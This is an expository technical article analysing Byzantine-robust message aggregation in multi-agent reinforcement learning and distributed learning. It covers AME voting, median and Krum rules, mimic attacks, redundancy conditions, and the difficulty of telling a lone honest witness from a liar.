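A single witness can sometimes win a vote over discrete actions. Suppose there are nine possible actions, and the seven pairs that contain the witness's report all lead to a vote for turning north. North wins if the votes from the other 21 pairs are spread over the remaining actions and none gets more than six. A lone attacker could win in the same way, so for discrete actions Sun and colleagues require the leading action to have more votes than the number of subsets that could contain an attacker's message. With two attackers and 28 pairs, that means at least 14 votes. The receiver can check this condition at every step. It is likely to fail when honest messages point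 in different directions, and then the guarantee no longer applies. If the 21 pairs without the witness are all equally uninformative, however, the policy will probably propose the same action for each of them, and the witness loses by 21 votes to 7.

### What the guarantee compares against

Sun and colleagues also prove that, for discrete actions, if the vote is clear enough at every step, the team's total reward under attack is at least the lowest reward the policy could get from random subsets of honest messages with no attack. But 21 of the 28 pairs leave out a lone witness, and a series of draws could leave it out every time, so the guaranteed minimum can be the reward of a receiver that never hears about the fire.

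The guarantee for numerical actions subtracts a penalty. Let V be the expected reward of the policy when it acts on random subsets of honest messages with no attack. Under attack, AME's expected reward is at least

$$V - \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the range that honest subsets suggest, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest difference in where those actions lead. $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value the total reward can have, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 in immediate reward lowers the guaranteed minimum by 10.

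Sun and colleagues use the example of a car to show why actions within the range are usually safe. If some honest messages suggest driving at 40 mph and others at 50, then 45 is also safe. But suppose most pairs suggest 40 and the pairs that include a witness suggest stopping. The range then runs from 0 to 40, so it includes driving on at 40. Because stopping and driving on have very different consequences, both ε terms are large and the guarantee is weak. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action inside the range may be unsafe in extreme cases.

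For a lone witness, voting may even be worse than acting on a single random pair of messages. A random pair includes the witness a quarter of the time, so over ten steps its report has a 94% chance of getting through at least once. If the other 21 pairs agree at each step, the vote goes against the witness all ten times. However, a random pair lets a lone attacker through just as often. Sun and colleagues tested a version with one random subset per step, and in their food-gathering task it earned less under attack than the full vote but much more than an undefended policy.

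### Three tests of the same defence

Sun and colleagues tested AME mainly on two tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors look for food of their own colour and avoid poison. An agent that finds another's food sends that agent its own location and distance from the food. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products for 300 buyers, and each sends the others the demand it has observed. Both tests used k = 2, the largest value allowed with two attackers. With one or two attackers, AME earned about as much reward as with none, and with three it still did better than an undefended policy or one trained against simulated attacks. Under the strongest attacks, those two policies sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

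AME suits some tasks better than others. All the distributors draw their buyers from the same population, so each message is a noisy measurement of the same demand, which is the ideal case for a median. FoodCollector is harder for AME, since at first perhaps only one teammate has found a given piece of food. But each agent keeps the latest message from every teammate, so redundancy may build up over a 200-step episode if several teammates pass the same food.

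In a third task, nine agents each saw a small patch of a handwritten digit and moved around the image for five steps before classifying it. AME stayed accurate under attack there too. Although the agents looked at different places, their messages encoded beliefs about the same thing, which digit it was.

When Sun and colleagues varied AME's subset size k with nobody attacking, the agents did better with larger subsets because each decision drew on more information. Under attack, larger subsets were riskier. The researchers suggest first removing messages that look malicious, which would allow a larger k. With 30 agents and three attackers, the largest k allowed is 5, but removing one attacker raises it to 8. To identify suspicious messages, they compute the action that each message would lead to on its own and measure its distance from the median of those actions. Averaged over twenty episodes,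 this distance clearly separated two hacked agents from six honest ones. An honest witness would also stand out when it reports something unusual, though averaging over many episodes should make it look more ordinary.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, reported much less favourable results for AME. They compared it with their own method, which weights messages by estimated reliability, on three tasks with five agents each. They measured how many steps a team needed to finish, averaged over 500 episodes for each of five training runs. AME gave some protection, but they say it performed badly enough without attacks to drag down its overall results. The other defence they compared, training against simulated attacks, reduced performance only slightly when nobody attacked. They blame AME's poor performance without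 attacks on its reliance on consensus, which protects agents from a few malicious messages but also keeps them from getting "exclusive information".

The tasks make this explanation plausible. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, and no other agent can see it, so the four messages an agent receives may point to four different treasures. In Predator Prey, five agents that can see only one square around them must all reach a fixed prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The first agent to find the prey is the only one that can see it until another gets close. The third task is a version of Food Collector, which both studies use, though with nine agents in one and five in the other.

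Team size matters because of the condition on k. With five agents, the receiver gets four messages. To guard against one attacker it has to use k = 1, because only three of the six possible pairs are free of the attacker, and the condition requires more than half. Each proposal then rests on a single message, so the policy never combines two reports. Yu and colleagues do not state which k they used, so it is unclear whether AME was this constrained. A larger k would have given each proposal more information but lost the guarantee.

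Sun and colleagues measured the reward of one attacked agent and fixed the number of compromised messages, while Yu and colleagues timed the whole team and corrupted each message with a given probability. A team's time depends on its slowest member, so one agent that misses a report can delay everyone. The learning algorithms also differed, and in Treasure Hunt and Predator Prey the agents learned what to send instead of following a fixed format. Yu and colleagues did not run a test that changed only the number of witnesses, so their results are consistent with the loss of exclusive information but don't isolate it as the cause. Each group was also comparing its own method with others, and either may have put more effort into tuning its own.

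A more recent test found no loss from adding AME. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, added it to T2MAC and I2C, two systems in which agents learn whom to communicate with. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team completed its task, first without an attacker and then against one trained to do as much damage as possible.

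| Task and number of agents | System | No attack | No attack, with AME | Attack | Attack, with AME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft combat, 9 | T2MAC | 81.2 | 82.2 | 27.8 | 37.6 |
| | I2C | 76.9 | 77.1 | 22.4 | 33.9 |
| Cooperative Navigation, 7 | T2MAC | 87.4 | 88.3 | 30.1 | 42.4 |
| | I2C | 80.1 | 81.4 | 24.3 | 38.1 |
| Traffic Junction, 10 | T2MAC | 91.7 | 91.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| | I2C | 85.2 | 87.3 | 37.7 | 43.6 |
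| Predator Prey, 8 | T2MAC | 88.6 | 89.2 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| | I2C | 82.4 | 84.2 | 32.5 | 37.2 |

With no attack, AME raised the score in all eight cases, by between 0.2 and 2.1 points. The table has no error bars, and gains this small may be noise. Training on random subsets may also have helped a little by making the agents less dependent on any one teammate.

AME protected these teams much less than it did in the tests by Sun and colleagues. In StarCraft, T2MAC with AME fell from 82.2% to 37.6% under attack, whereas Sun and colleagues found almost no drop with up to two attackers. A large k would explain both the weak protection and why AME did not lower performance without an attack, since AME becomes the undefended policy as k approaches n. This is only a guess, because the main text does not give k or the number of messages attacked. An attack on more messages than AME can tolerate would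 also explain the weak protection, and high redundancy in the four tasks would explain why AME did not lower performance without an attack. Ma and colleagues, too, included AME as a baseline for their own method.

### Measuring clean performance

If a defence barely lowers the score when there is no attack, that can also mean the messages were not worth much. If agents do nearly as well without communication, a defence can discard every message and the score will hardly change. Yu and colleagues estimated how much their tasks depended on messages by adding random noise to the messages, and found that Treasure Hunt depended on them most and Predator Prey least. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, scores drop steeply under attack, which shows that bad messages do damage but not that honest ones help.

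A fair measurement therefore needs three scores without an attacker: one with no communication, one with undefended communication and one with the defence. The share of the benefit of communication that survives the defence is then

$$\frac{J_{\text{defended}} - J_{\text{none}}}{J_{\text{undefended}} - J_{\text{none}}}$$

where J is the average reward. A value of 1 means that the defence costs nothing, and 0 means that the team might as well not communicate. Sun and colleagues did report the reward of an agent that receives no messages alongside their main results, so their tests allow this comparison.

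Even this ratio can hide the loss of rare information, as Karimireddy and colleagues showed for gradients in their digit experiment with no attackers. The table adds centred clipping and gives test accuracy, in per cent, for machines with similar mixes of digits and for machines with different mixes.

| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |
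| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |

The machines with rare digits had information that the others lacked. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that when data differs this much, no single machine is representative of the whole, and rules that look for a typical gradient keep excluding the atypical ones. Giving each machine more examples per step can fix a similar failure caused by noise, but it does not help here because the gradients really do differ. Centred clipping lost nothing, perhaps because it limits each gradient's influence without discarding any.

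The median's 80% looks like a moderate loss only because the few digits its classifier had learned made up most of the test. Similarly, suppose that in one mission out of a hundred, only one member of a search team can see a fire. If the team's defence discards every such report and the team fails each time, its average success rate drops by one point. The differences between AME and no defence in the table from Ma and colleagues are about that size, so such a drop could easily pass for noise there. To detect the loss, one would have to score single-witness missions separately. Treasure Hunt comes closest to such a test, since every treasure in it has only one witness.

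## How does honest disagreement give an attacker cover?

The losses described so far happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also exploit the differences between honest messages. It can copy an honest teammate to add weight to one side of an existing disagreement. It can invent a report and pass for a lone witness, because real lone reports also occur. It can get a real witness ignored, because that witness already looks unusual. It can also get moderately wrong values past a filter, because a filter that keeps widely spread honest messages must accept a wide range.

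### Copying an honest teammate

Around the bend in the corridor, the two compromised senders decided the median by sending 0 or 10, values that honest teammates were also sending. Karimireddy and colleagues used this idea in an attack on model training called mimic. The compromised workers (machines that compute gradients) pick one honest worker and send whatever it sends at every step. They can copy any honest worker, but some are better targets. During roughly the first pass through the data, the attackers find the direction in which honest gradients vary most, and then they copy the worker whose gradients extend furthest in that direction. This requires access to the honest workers' gradients, which the paper assumes the attackers have.

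A simple example from the paper shows why honest disagreement hurts a median. Each honest worker sends a long vector whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, so the true average of every entry is 0. Suppose there are 20 honest workers and five compromised ones that all copy honest worker 1. In any entry, the median takes worker 1's value if at least 13 of the 25 messages share it. Six already do, so agreement from at least seven of the other 19 honest workers is enough, which happens in about 92% of entries. If the five extra workers had been honest, the median would have matched worker 1 in only 58% of entries.

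Krum does no better. With 25 messages and f = 5, it scores each message by its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Five of worker 1's neighbours are copies at distance zero, so its score is only about 72% of anyone else's, and Krum picks its message almost every time. The mean moves much less:

$$\bar{x} = 0.8\,\bar{y} + 0.2\,x_1$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the honest average and $x_1$ is worker 1's message. The attack takes the mean a fifth of the way towards worker 1, while the median and Krum go most or all of the way.

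Karimireddy and colleagues tested the mimic attack on images of handwritten digits, with 5 of 25 workers compromised. In one condition, all the workers held similar data. In the other, the researchers sorted the images by digit and cut them into 20 equal parts, one for each honest worker, so each held images of only one or two digits. Every digit was about equally common overall. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs of 600 training steps.

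| Rule | Similar data | Data split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |

On the split data, undefended averaging did best and Krum did worst, as the example would suggest. Centred clipping lost nothing in the earlier test without attackers and little here. Results for the geometric median and Krum varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 9 and 7 points. The experiment did not include a run on the split data without attackers, so part of the loss may come from the bias that these rules show even when every worker is honest.

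When workers hold similar data, an attacker gains little by copying one of them, because that worker's gradient is already close to the average. The remaining difference is noise from the 32 images each worker samples per step, and it changes direction each time, so the errors tend to cancel. But if the copied worker holds only images of sevens, its gradient differs from the average in much the same way at every step, and the errors add up.

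A filter that uses only the messages' values cannot distinguish the copies from the honest worker's original. All six messages are identical, so the filter must keep them all or reject them all, and rejecting them also discards the honest worker's message.

One could instead merge identical messages into one. This would defeat exact copies of long gradients, since two honest workers almost never produce the same thousands of numbers, but attackers could get around it by adding a little noise to each copy. Merging short messages also does harm, because honest teammates often send the same value. In the bend example, it would reduce the four 0s and three 10s to one of each, and a liar who sent 5 would then supply the median of 0, 5 and 10.

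### Inventing a witness or discrediting a real one

A compromised teammate can exploit the same ambiguity by reporting a fire that does not exist. As with the 9 in the corridor, the receiver cannot tell this false report from an honest one by a lone witness.

A lone report looks more suspicious when honest teammates rarely send one. Suppose five honest teammates look down the same corridor, and each sensor independently misses a fire one time in twenty. A real fire would then produce exactly one report only about three times in 100,000. If only one teammate can see the corridor, a real fire never produces more than one report, so an invented report no longer stands out.

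Invented reports also make real ones less believable. Suppose there is a fire in one mission out of a hundred, and its only honest witness always reports it. If a compromised teammate raises a false alarm in one of every hundred missions without a fire, a lone report is true about half the time. If it does so in one of every ten, a lone report is true only 9% of the time. A receiver should then take a one-minute detour only if the harm from a fire would be worse than a delay of about 11 minutes. The attacker doesn't have to be present in the mission where the fire breaks out if the receiver has learned from earlier missions to distrust lone reports.

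An attacker can also discredit a witness by agreeing with everyone else. Suppose the receiver rejects any message that lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average of the messages it receives. Six honest teammates report 0 and one reports 10. The 10 lies 2.45 standard deviations from the average, so the receiver keeps it. If two compromised teammates also report 0, the average and the standard deviation both fall. The 10 then lies 2.83 standard deviations from the average, so the receiver rejects it. Two honest teammates who had seen nothing would have had the same effect, so the attack is very hard to prove afterwards.

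### Room inside the cut-off

Worse, the filter in that example accepts false messages from two compromised teammates who agree with each other, even though it rejects a lone witness. If the seven honest teammates all send 0 and the two compromised ones both send a million, each million is only 1.87 standard deviations from the average. The false messages raise the standard deviation along with the average, so the receiver keeps them however large the value is.

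A receiver can avoid this by fixing the cut-off in advance, from runs in which nobody attacks. It then has to choose how many honest messages it can afford to lose. If honest messages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around a known centre, a cut-off at 2.58σ keeps 99% of them. Attackers who know the cut-off can place their messages just inside it. If f of n senders do this on the same side and the receiver averages everything it keeps, they shift the expected average by

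$$\frac{f}{n}\times 2.58\,\sigma$$

The table gives the result for nine senders, two of them compromised.

| Honest standard deviation | Cut-off that keeps 99% | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 7.73 | 1.72 |

When the honest spread triples, so does the error that the attackers can cause without having any message rejected. The receiver could keep the cut-off at 2.58 when σ is 3, but it would then reject 39% of honest messages, or between two and three of the seven in a typical round. The two malicious messages would then make up a larger share of those left, so the shift would fall only to about 0.86, not to 0.57.

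This kind of filter works even less well when honest messages fall into two groups. Around the bend, the honest messages have an average of 4.29 and a standard deviation of 4.95. A cut-off at 2.58 standard deviations would accept everything from about −8.5 to 17, which includes every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

Attackers facing a median can stay much closer to the centre. In the "a little is enough" attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues include in their experiments, the compromised workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and send a value slightly to one side of the mean. With 5 of 25 workers compromised, they send the mean minus about 0.25 standard deviations. If honest values are normally distributed, about 40% of them, or eight of the 20, are even lower. Those eight and the attackers' five make up 13 of the 25 values, so the median is the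 attackers' value. To exclude that value with a symmetrical cut-off, the server would also have to reject about 80% of honest values.

The shift is again proportional to the spread of the honest messages. A quarter of a standard deviation is a small error, but the attackers can repeat it in the same direction at every training step. A receiver that uses each message once is less vulnerable to this than one that keeps a running estimate.

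Researchers now include this kind of attack in their tests. In a simulation with 20 workers, *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) places malicious values 0.9 standard deviations from the honest median. If honest values are normally distributed, more than a third of them would lie further out. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) has attackers search numerically for the most extreme value that the aggregator will still select.

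Attackers can even look more typical than honest workers. In one digit-classification run by Karimireddy and colleagues, a few of the 20 workers trained on false labels, with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. Krum, which selects the most typical gradient, picked one from these workers almost every time. The false gradients were probably nearer the middle because the compromised workers had access to the whole training set, while each honest worker had examples of only one or two digits.

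In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) use gradient experiments to show how much uneven data across workers matters when the number of attackers stays the same. They trained digit classifiers with the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum, under five attacks that included mimic and "a little is enough". Attackers always controlled fewer than half of the workers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the rules, the attacks and the course of training.

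| Compromised workers | Mildly uneven data | Very uneven data | Very uneven data, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 84.6 | 93.0 |
| 6 | 86.1 | 58.8 | 88.9 |
| 8 | 66.3 | 17.3 | 54.5 |

Honest disagreement does the most harm when there are many attackers to exploit it. With two compromised workers, results were less than two points worse on very uneven data than on mildly uneven data. The gap was 27 points with six compromised workers and 49 with eight.

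The last column shows the effect of Erbani and colleagues' remedy. Each honest worker multiplies the loss on an image by its digit's share in an agreed target, divided by that digit's share in the worker's own data. If two thirds of a worker's images are sevens and the target is one third, each seven counts half. This makes honest gradients more alike without changing the aggregator. With six compromised workers, accuracy rose by 30 points, which is good evidence that the attackers had been relying on the differences among honest gradients.

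The remedy needs workers that hold some examples of most digits, since no weight can make up for a digit a worker has never seen. It would also do little for the corridor, because a teammate in another room has no observation of the fire to reweight.

### Accepted values in multi-agent learning

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) raises the same concern about agents that learn together. Each agent sees the full state of the environment but receives a private reward, and must learn what is good for the team on average. The agents' messages are vectors of learned parameters, which encode estimates of the team's reward and of future returns, and each agent repeatedly averages its own vector with those of its neighbours. Earlier defences replace this average with a trimmed mean, which, according to Lee and Panagou, leaves two sources of error.

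Malicious values that stay within the accepted range enter the average at every update and pull it in the attacker's direction, so the agents settle near, but not at, the result they would have reached without an attack. Trimming can also skew the result, because each agent decides alone which messages to drop. Agent A may drop B's message while B keeps A's, and A's private reward then counts for more in the team's estimate than B's, even though both are honest.

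Their remedy compares copies of the same message instead of messages from different teammates. Each agent sends its vector to its neighbours, then forwards the vectors it received. A receiver thus gets several copies of each teammate's vector by different routes, and accepts a version only if enough copies match.

Suppose an attacker can corrupt one transmission per step and two agents are linked by three routes, each with at most one agent in between. At least two true copies and at most one forged copy arrive, so the receiver accepts any version that appears twice. In general, with r routes and at most F corrupted transmissions, the receiver accepts a version that appears at least r − F times, and r must be greater than 2F.

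The spread of honest messages gives an attacker no cover against a check that compares copies of the same message sent by different routes. The receiver accepts a teammate's vector if the copies agree, even if it is unlike every other vector in the team. A teammate who is the only one to observe something would need several routes to the receiver, but would not need another teammate to have observed it too.

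The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every agent is honest and follows the protocol, and the attacker can only alter or block transmissions.
- The attacker corrupts at most F transmissions per time step, counting both the sending and the forwarding round.
- Any two agents share either at least r short routes or at most r − 2F − 1, and the pairs with at least r connect the whole team. Linking r agents to everyone else satisfies this.
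- The estimates are linear in their parameters, and the learning rates and rewards meet some standard conditions.

The first assumption is the most restrictive. Matching copies show only that a message arrived as its sender wrote it. If a compromised teammate sends every neighbour the same false vector, all the copies match and the receiver accepts it, so the method protects against hijacked radio links but not compromised teammates.

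Lee and Panagou simulated ten agents arranging themselves in a circle. The agents used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. With one or two corrupted transmissions per step, the relay method earned about as much reward as an unattacked team, while the trimmed mean earned visibly less. The gap is consistent with both errors they describe, but the test does not measure them separately.

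An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that trimming can do damage even when the malicious values are easy to spot. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), ten robots learned which pair to assign to each of six tasks. The honest estimates started between 0 and 50, and the attacker replaced the values on one randomly chosen link per round with 10,000. Robots using a defence that filters out extreme values learned the wrong pair for four of the six tasks, while those using the relay method learned the best pair for all six.

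The filter should remove a value of 10,000, so malicious values that got through it probably don't explain these mistakes. Lee and Panagou blame the uneven exchange of information that filtering creates. The task's design may have made this worse. Only a robot in the chosen pair bears the cost of using it, and the others record zero. The filter may therefore have removed some of the few estimates that reflected the real cost.

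The relay method also increases communication, since each agent forwards its neighbours' messages as well as sending its own. In the worst case, traffic grows with the square of the number of neighbours. Even if every message arrives intact, a compromised teammate can still do harm through its actions. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study teammates that secretly replace the actions the team assigned to them. Filtering messages cannot undo the damage this causes.

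## When can a lone honest report be told from a lie?

If only one teammate can see a fact, the others cannot tell from the messages alone whether its report is true, even when relayed copies show that the report arrived unaltered.

In the corridor example, the lone 9 may come from a fifth teammate who is honest and has seen a fire, or from one who is compromised and has invented it. The receiver gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 either way, so any rule that uses only the messages gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one. Depending on the rule, the receiver may enter a burning corridor or take a pointless detour.

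Tossing a coin does not help, because a rule that goes in with probability p errs with probability p when there is a fire and 1 − p when there is none, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Asking the fifth teammate for more detail does not help either if a compromised sender can produce whatever an honest witness would have sent. A compromised lone witness can also report 0 during a fire, and that 0 looks the same as an honest report from a clear corridor.

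This argument applies to every rule, including one that treats every report as honest, whereas the earlier limit on the influence of f witnesses applied only to rules that resist f liars.

### How many witnesses are enough

Suppose at most f senders are compromised, and honest senders do not make mistakes. If f + 1 senders report the same fire, at least one of them is honest, so the fire is real. If only f report it, they may all be lying.

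For the receiver to be sure of getting f + 1 honest reports, more than f + 1 senders must be able to see the corridor, because compromised ones may deny the fire. Let W be the corridor's redundancy, or its number of potential witnesses. At least W − f of them are honest, so the receiver needs

$$W - f \ge f + 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad W \ge 2f + 1$$

With only 2f potential witnesses, f may report a fire while the other f report a clear corridor, and either half could be lying. The table shows what the receiver can conclude if up to two senders may be compromised.

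| Potential witnesses | What their reports establish |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Nothing for certain, since all of them may be compromised |
| 3 or 4 | The truth if at least three agree; otherwise only that someone is lying |
| 5 or more | The truth, which is whatever the majority reports |

A receiver that detours whenever anyone reports a fire needs only f + 1 potential witnesses to avoid missing a fire, because at least one witness is honest.

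The receiver has to count only the senders who could have seen the fire. Suppose five of nine teammates can see the corridor where the fire is, and two of those five are compromised. The three honest ones report 10, the two compromised ones report 0, and the four teammates elsewhere also send 0 because they have nothing to report. The median of all nine messages is 0, but the median of the five messages from teammates who can see the corridor is 10.

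When every sender can observe the same thing, the condition reduces to an honest majority. *The Internet of Things* (2018) describes sensors that each report one of two hypotheses to a central device. An attacker must control at least half of the sensors to make the hypotheses indistinguishable. If the attacker controls fewer, the device can declare a hazard once enough sensors report one.

The receiver also has to count distinct observers, not messages. *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Tseng, Vaidya and Bhandari, 2012) analyses a procedure for spreading one sender's message through a network. Nodes linked directly to the original sender accept its message at once. Any other node accepts a value when f + 1 different neighbours have sent it, and then passes it on. If at most f neighbours of any honest node are compromised, no honest node can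 be the first to accept a false value, because it would need to receive that value from f + 1 neighbours and at most f would send it.

But Tseng and colleagues assume that the original sender is honest. If it lies, the relays will spread the lie, and a distant receiver may hear of a fire from f + 1 honest neighbours that haven't seen one and are all repeating the same sender's report.

Witnesses may also be several links away from the agents that need their reports. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (2019) calls an agent a "source agent" for two hypotheses if its own observations can tell them apart. With no attackers, one source agent for each pair of hypotheses is enough to learn the truth if information can travel through the network. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives a condition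 for learning the truth despite f compromised agents. Every group of non-source agents must include one with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. The group of all non-source agents has only source agents outside it, so there must be at least 2f + 1 source agents. Protecting against a single compromised agent therefore raises the number of witnesses needed from one to three.

### Redundancy without identical observations

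Three other fields have arrived at similar conditions, and in each of them senders can check one another without observing the same thing.

Control engineers try to determine the state of a machine, such as a robot's position and speed, when an attacker has altered some sensor readings. A system is s-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s of them are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that the state can be recovered despite s attacked sensors exactly when the system is 2s-sparse observable. Suppose two different states could explain the same readings, each with at most s sensors attacked. Removing every sensor attacked in either explanation removes at most 2s. The remaining sensors are honest in both explanations, so their readings fit both states, and the system is not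 2s-sparse observable. Conversely, if two states look alike after some 2s sensors are removed, the same full set of readings could come from either state, with the attacker controlling one half of those sensors in one case and the other half in the other.

If a robot moves at constant speed along a corridor, successive position readings also give its speed, so three position sensors are enough to recover both position and speed when one sensor is attacked, even without a speedometer. A hundred speedometers would not protect a single position sensor, because speed does not determine where the robot started. When the receiver counts the senders that can confirm a fact, it should therefore include those whose observations imply it.

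The theorem assumes that honest readings contain no noise and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses the same property to detect attacks on noisy systems. Checking the property can be slow because it may require testing every set of 2s sensors. With 20 sensors, three of them attacked, there are 38,760 such sets.

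In distributed optimisation, each agent has a cost function that gives the cost of every possible decision x, and the goal is to minimise the total cost of the honest agents. The condition here is 2f-redundancy. With $Q_i$ for agent i's cost function, it requires that

$$\bigcap_{i\in S_1}\arg\min_x Q_i(x) \;=\; \bigcap_{i\in S_2}\arg\min_x Q_i(x) \;\neq\; \emptyset$$

for any two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ of n − 2f agents. In other words, any n − 2f agents have the same best decisions in common. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, prove for smooth convex costs that an algorithm can find the honest agents' best decision despite f compromised agents if and only if this holds.

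For example, suppose four robots in different places each know the direction of a fire but not its distance. Each robot's observation is a line on the map, and its cost function is the squared distance from that line. If no two lines coincide or run parallel, any two honest lines cross only at the fire. With one robot compromised, three lines still meet at the fire and at most two can meet anywhere else, so the receiver can locate the fire and detect a false line that misses it, even though no two robots reported the same line. With only three robots, the liar's line may cross the two honest lines at different points. This leaves three crossings, each on two robots' lines, and the receiver cannot tell which one is the fire.

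The proof that the condition is necessary uses the same kind of indistinguishability as the corridor. Suppose that all n agents behave honestly, though one of them may be compromised. The algorithm cannot tell whether that agent should count, so its answer must minimise the total cost both with and without it. The answer must then also minimise that agent's own cost. Because this holds for every agent, exact protection requires a decision that is best for every honest agent at once. That is a strict requirement for honest agents with different goals, but a natural one for agents whose costs measure how well an explanation fits the facts.

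If the agents' costs are unrelated but never negative, Gupta and Vaidya can still give a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm finds a decision whose total cost to the honest agents, leaving out at most f of them, is no higher than the lowest total achievable for all the honest agents. The guarantee doesn't limit the cost to the agents left out, and one of them may be the only agent that knows about the fire.

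Real directions are slightly inaccurate, so honest lines rarely meet in a single point. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve and aims for an answer within a distance ε of the best one. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the matching condition, (2f, ε)-redundancy, is necessary and sufficient for getting close to the best decision.

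The same survey reports Gupta and Vaidya's view that redundancy arises naturally in distributed sensing and learning. That seems right when many sensors watch one object. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) points out that it is also trivially true when all agents draw their data from one distribution. But honest agents in a spread-out team lack that similarity, so the team would have to arrange for overlap, which reduces how much ground it covers.

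Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2025), in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus With Constraints*, consider agents that must agree on a point, such as a meeting place, that satisfies everybody's constraints, though each agent knows only its own. In one example, four uncompromised agents can all talk to one another, but each ignores one neighbour as a precaution. If agents 1, 2 and 3 all ignore agent 4, they agree on a point without learning of its constraint, and the team fails because agent 4 cannot join them without breaking that constraint.

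Their remedy is constraint redundancy, which requires that any φ agents' constraints together imply all the constraints. In a simulation with φ = 11, 30 honest agents were split into three groups of ten, and each group held a different pair of three constraints. Any 11 agents came from at least two groups, so together they knew all three constraints. The team converged on a point that satisfied all three, even though each agent had up to two compromised neighbours.

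Each constraint in the simulation had 20 holders, far more than the five needed to handle two liars by counting witnesses. The agents do not know who holds which constraint, and they filter one another's proposed points by position, which can remove honest points. φ has to allow for those losses, by an amount that grows with the number of coordinates in the point. The condition is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary, so a better filter might need fewer holders.

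### Teammates with different rewards

When agents learn together from private rewards, each agent is the only one that observes its own reward. In policy evaluation, the team estimates the expected total of future rewards for a fixed way of acting, averaged over all honest agents. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, prove that no algorithm can always do this when even one agent may be compromised.

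The proof uses n agents, where agent i receives a reward of i at every step. With ten agents, if agent 1 is compromised but follows the protocol exactly, the honest average is the average of 2 to 10, which is 6. If agent 10 is compromised instead and also follows the protocol, the honest average is the average of 1 to 9, which is 5. The messages are the same in both cases, so agents 2 to 9 reach the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them. This happens even though every agent can communicate with every other and see the full state of the environment, and the rewards are not random. If the rewards were a hundred times larger, the gap between the two correct answers would be a hundred times larger too.

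No other agent can check whether a compromised agent is reporting its true reward, so the team cannot simply include its report, even though a true report might do no harm.

Hairi and colleagues then relax the requirement, letting the estimate weight the honest agents unequally as long as no weight is negative. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f of the h honest agents get a positive weight. Take five agents with rewards 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5, one of whom may be compromised. The estimate must lie between 1 and 2 if the last agent is compromised, and between 2 and 5 if the first is. Only an estimate of 2 is acceptable in both cases. If the last agent is the compromised one, the honest agent with a reward of 1 therefore gets zero weight.

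Their own method, based on a trimmed mean, provably brings the honest agents to agreement when each learns a single parameter, but the proof doesn't establish what value they agree on. In a simulation with ten agents, two of them malicious, its error even under an attack designed against trimming was comparable to that of plain averaging with no attack. Lee and Panagou's relay method avoids these impossibility results only because it assumes that every agent is honest.

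### The value of a lone report

A receiver that cannot be certain can still weigh the risks. Suppose a corridor is hazardous with probability 0.05, and its only witness is compromised with probability 0.1. An honest witness always reports correctly, and a compromised one always reports a hazard. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hazard after a report is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.34$$

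The report is therefore more likely false than true. But if a collision carries a penalty of 10 and a detour a penalty of 1, the receiver should still take the detour, because ignoring the report carries an average penalty of 3.4.

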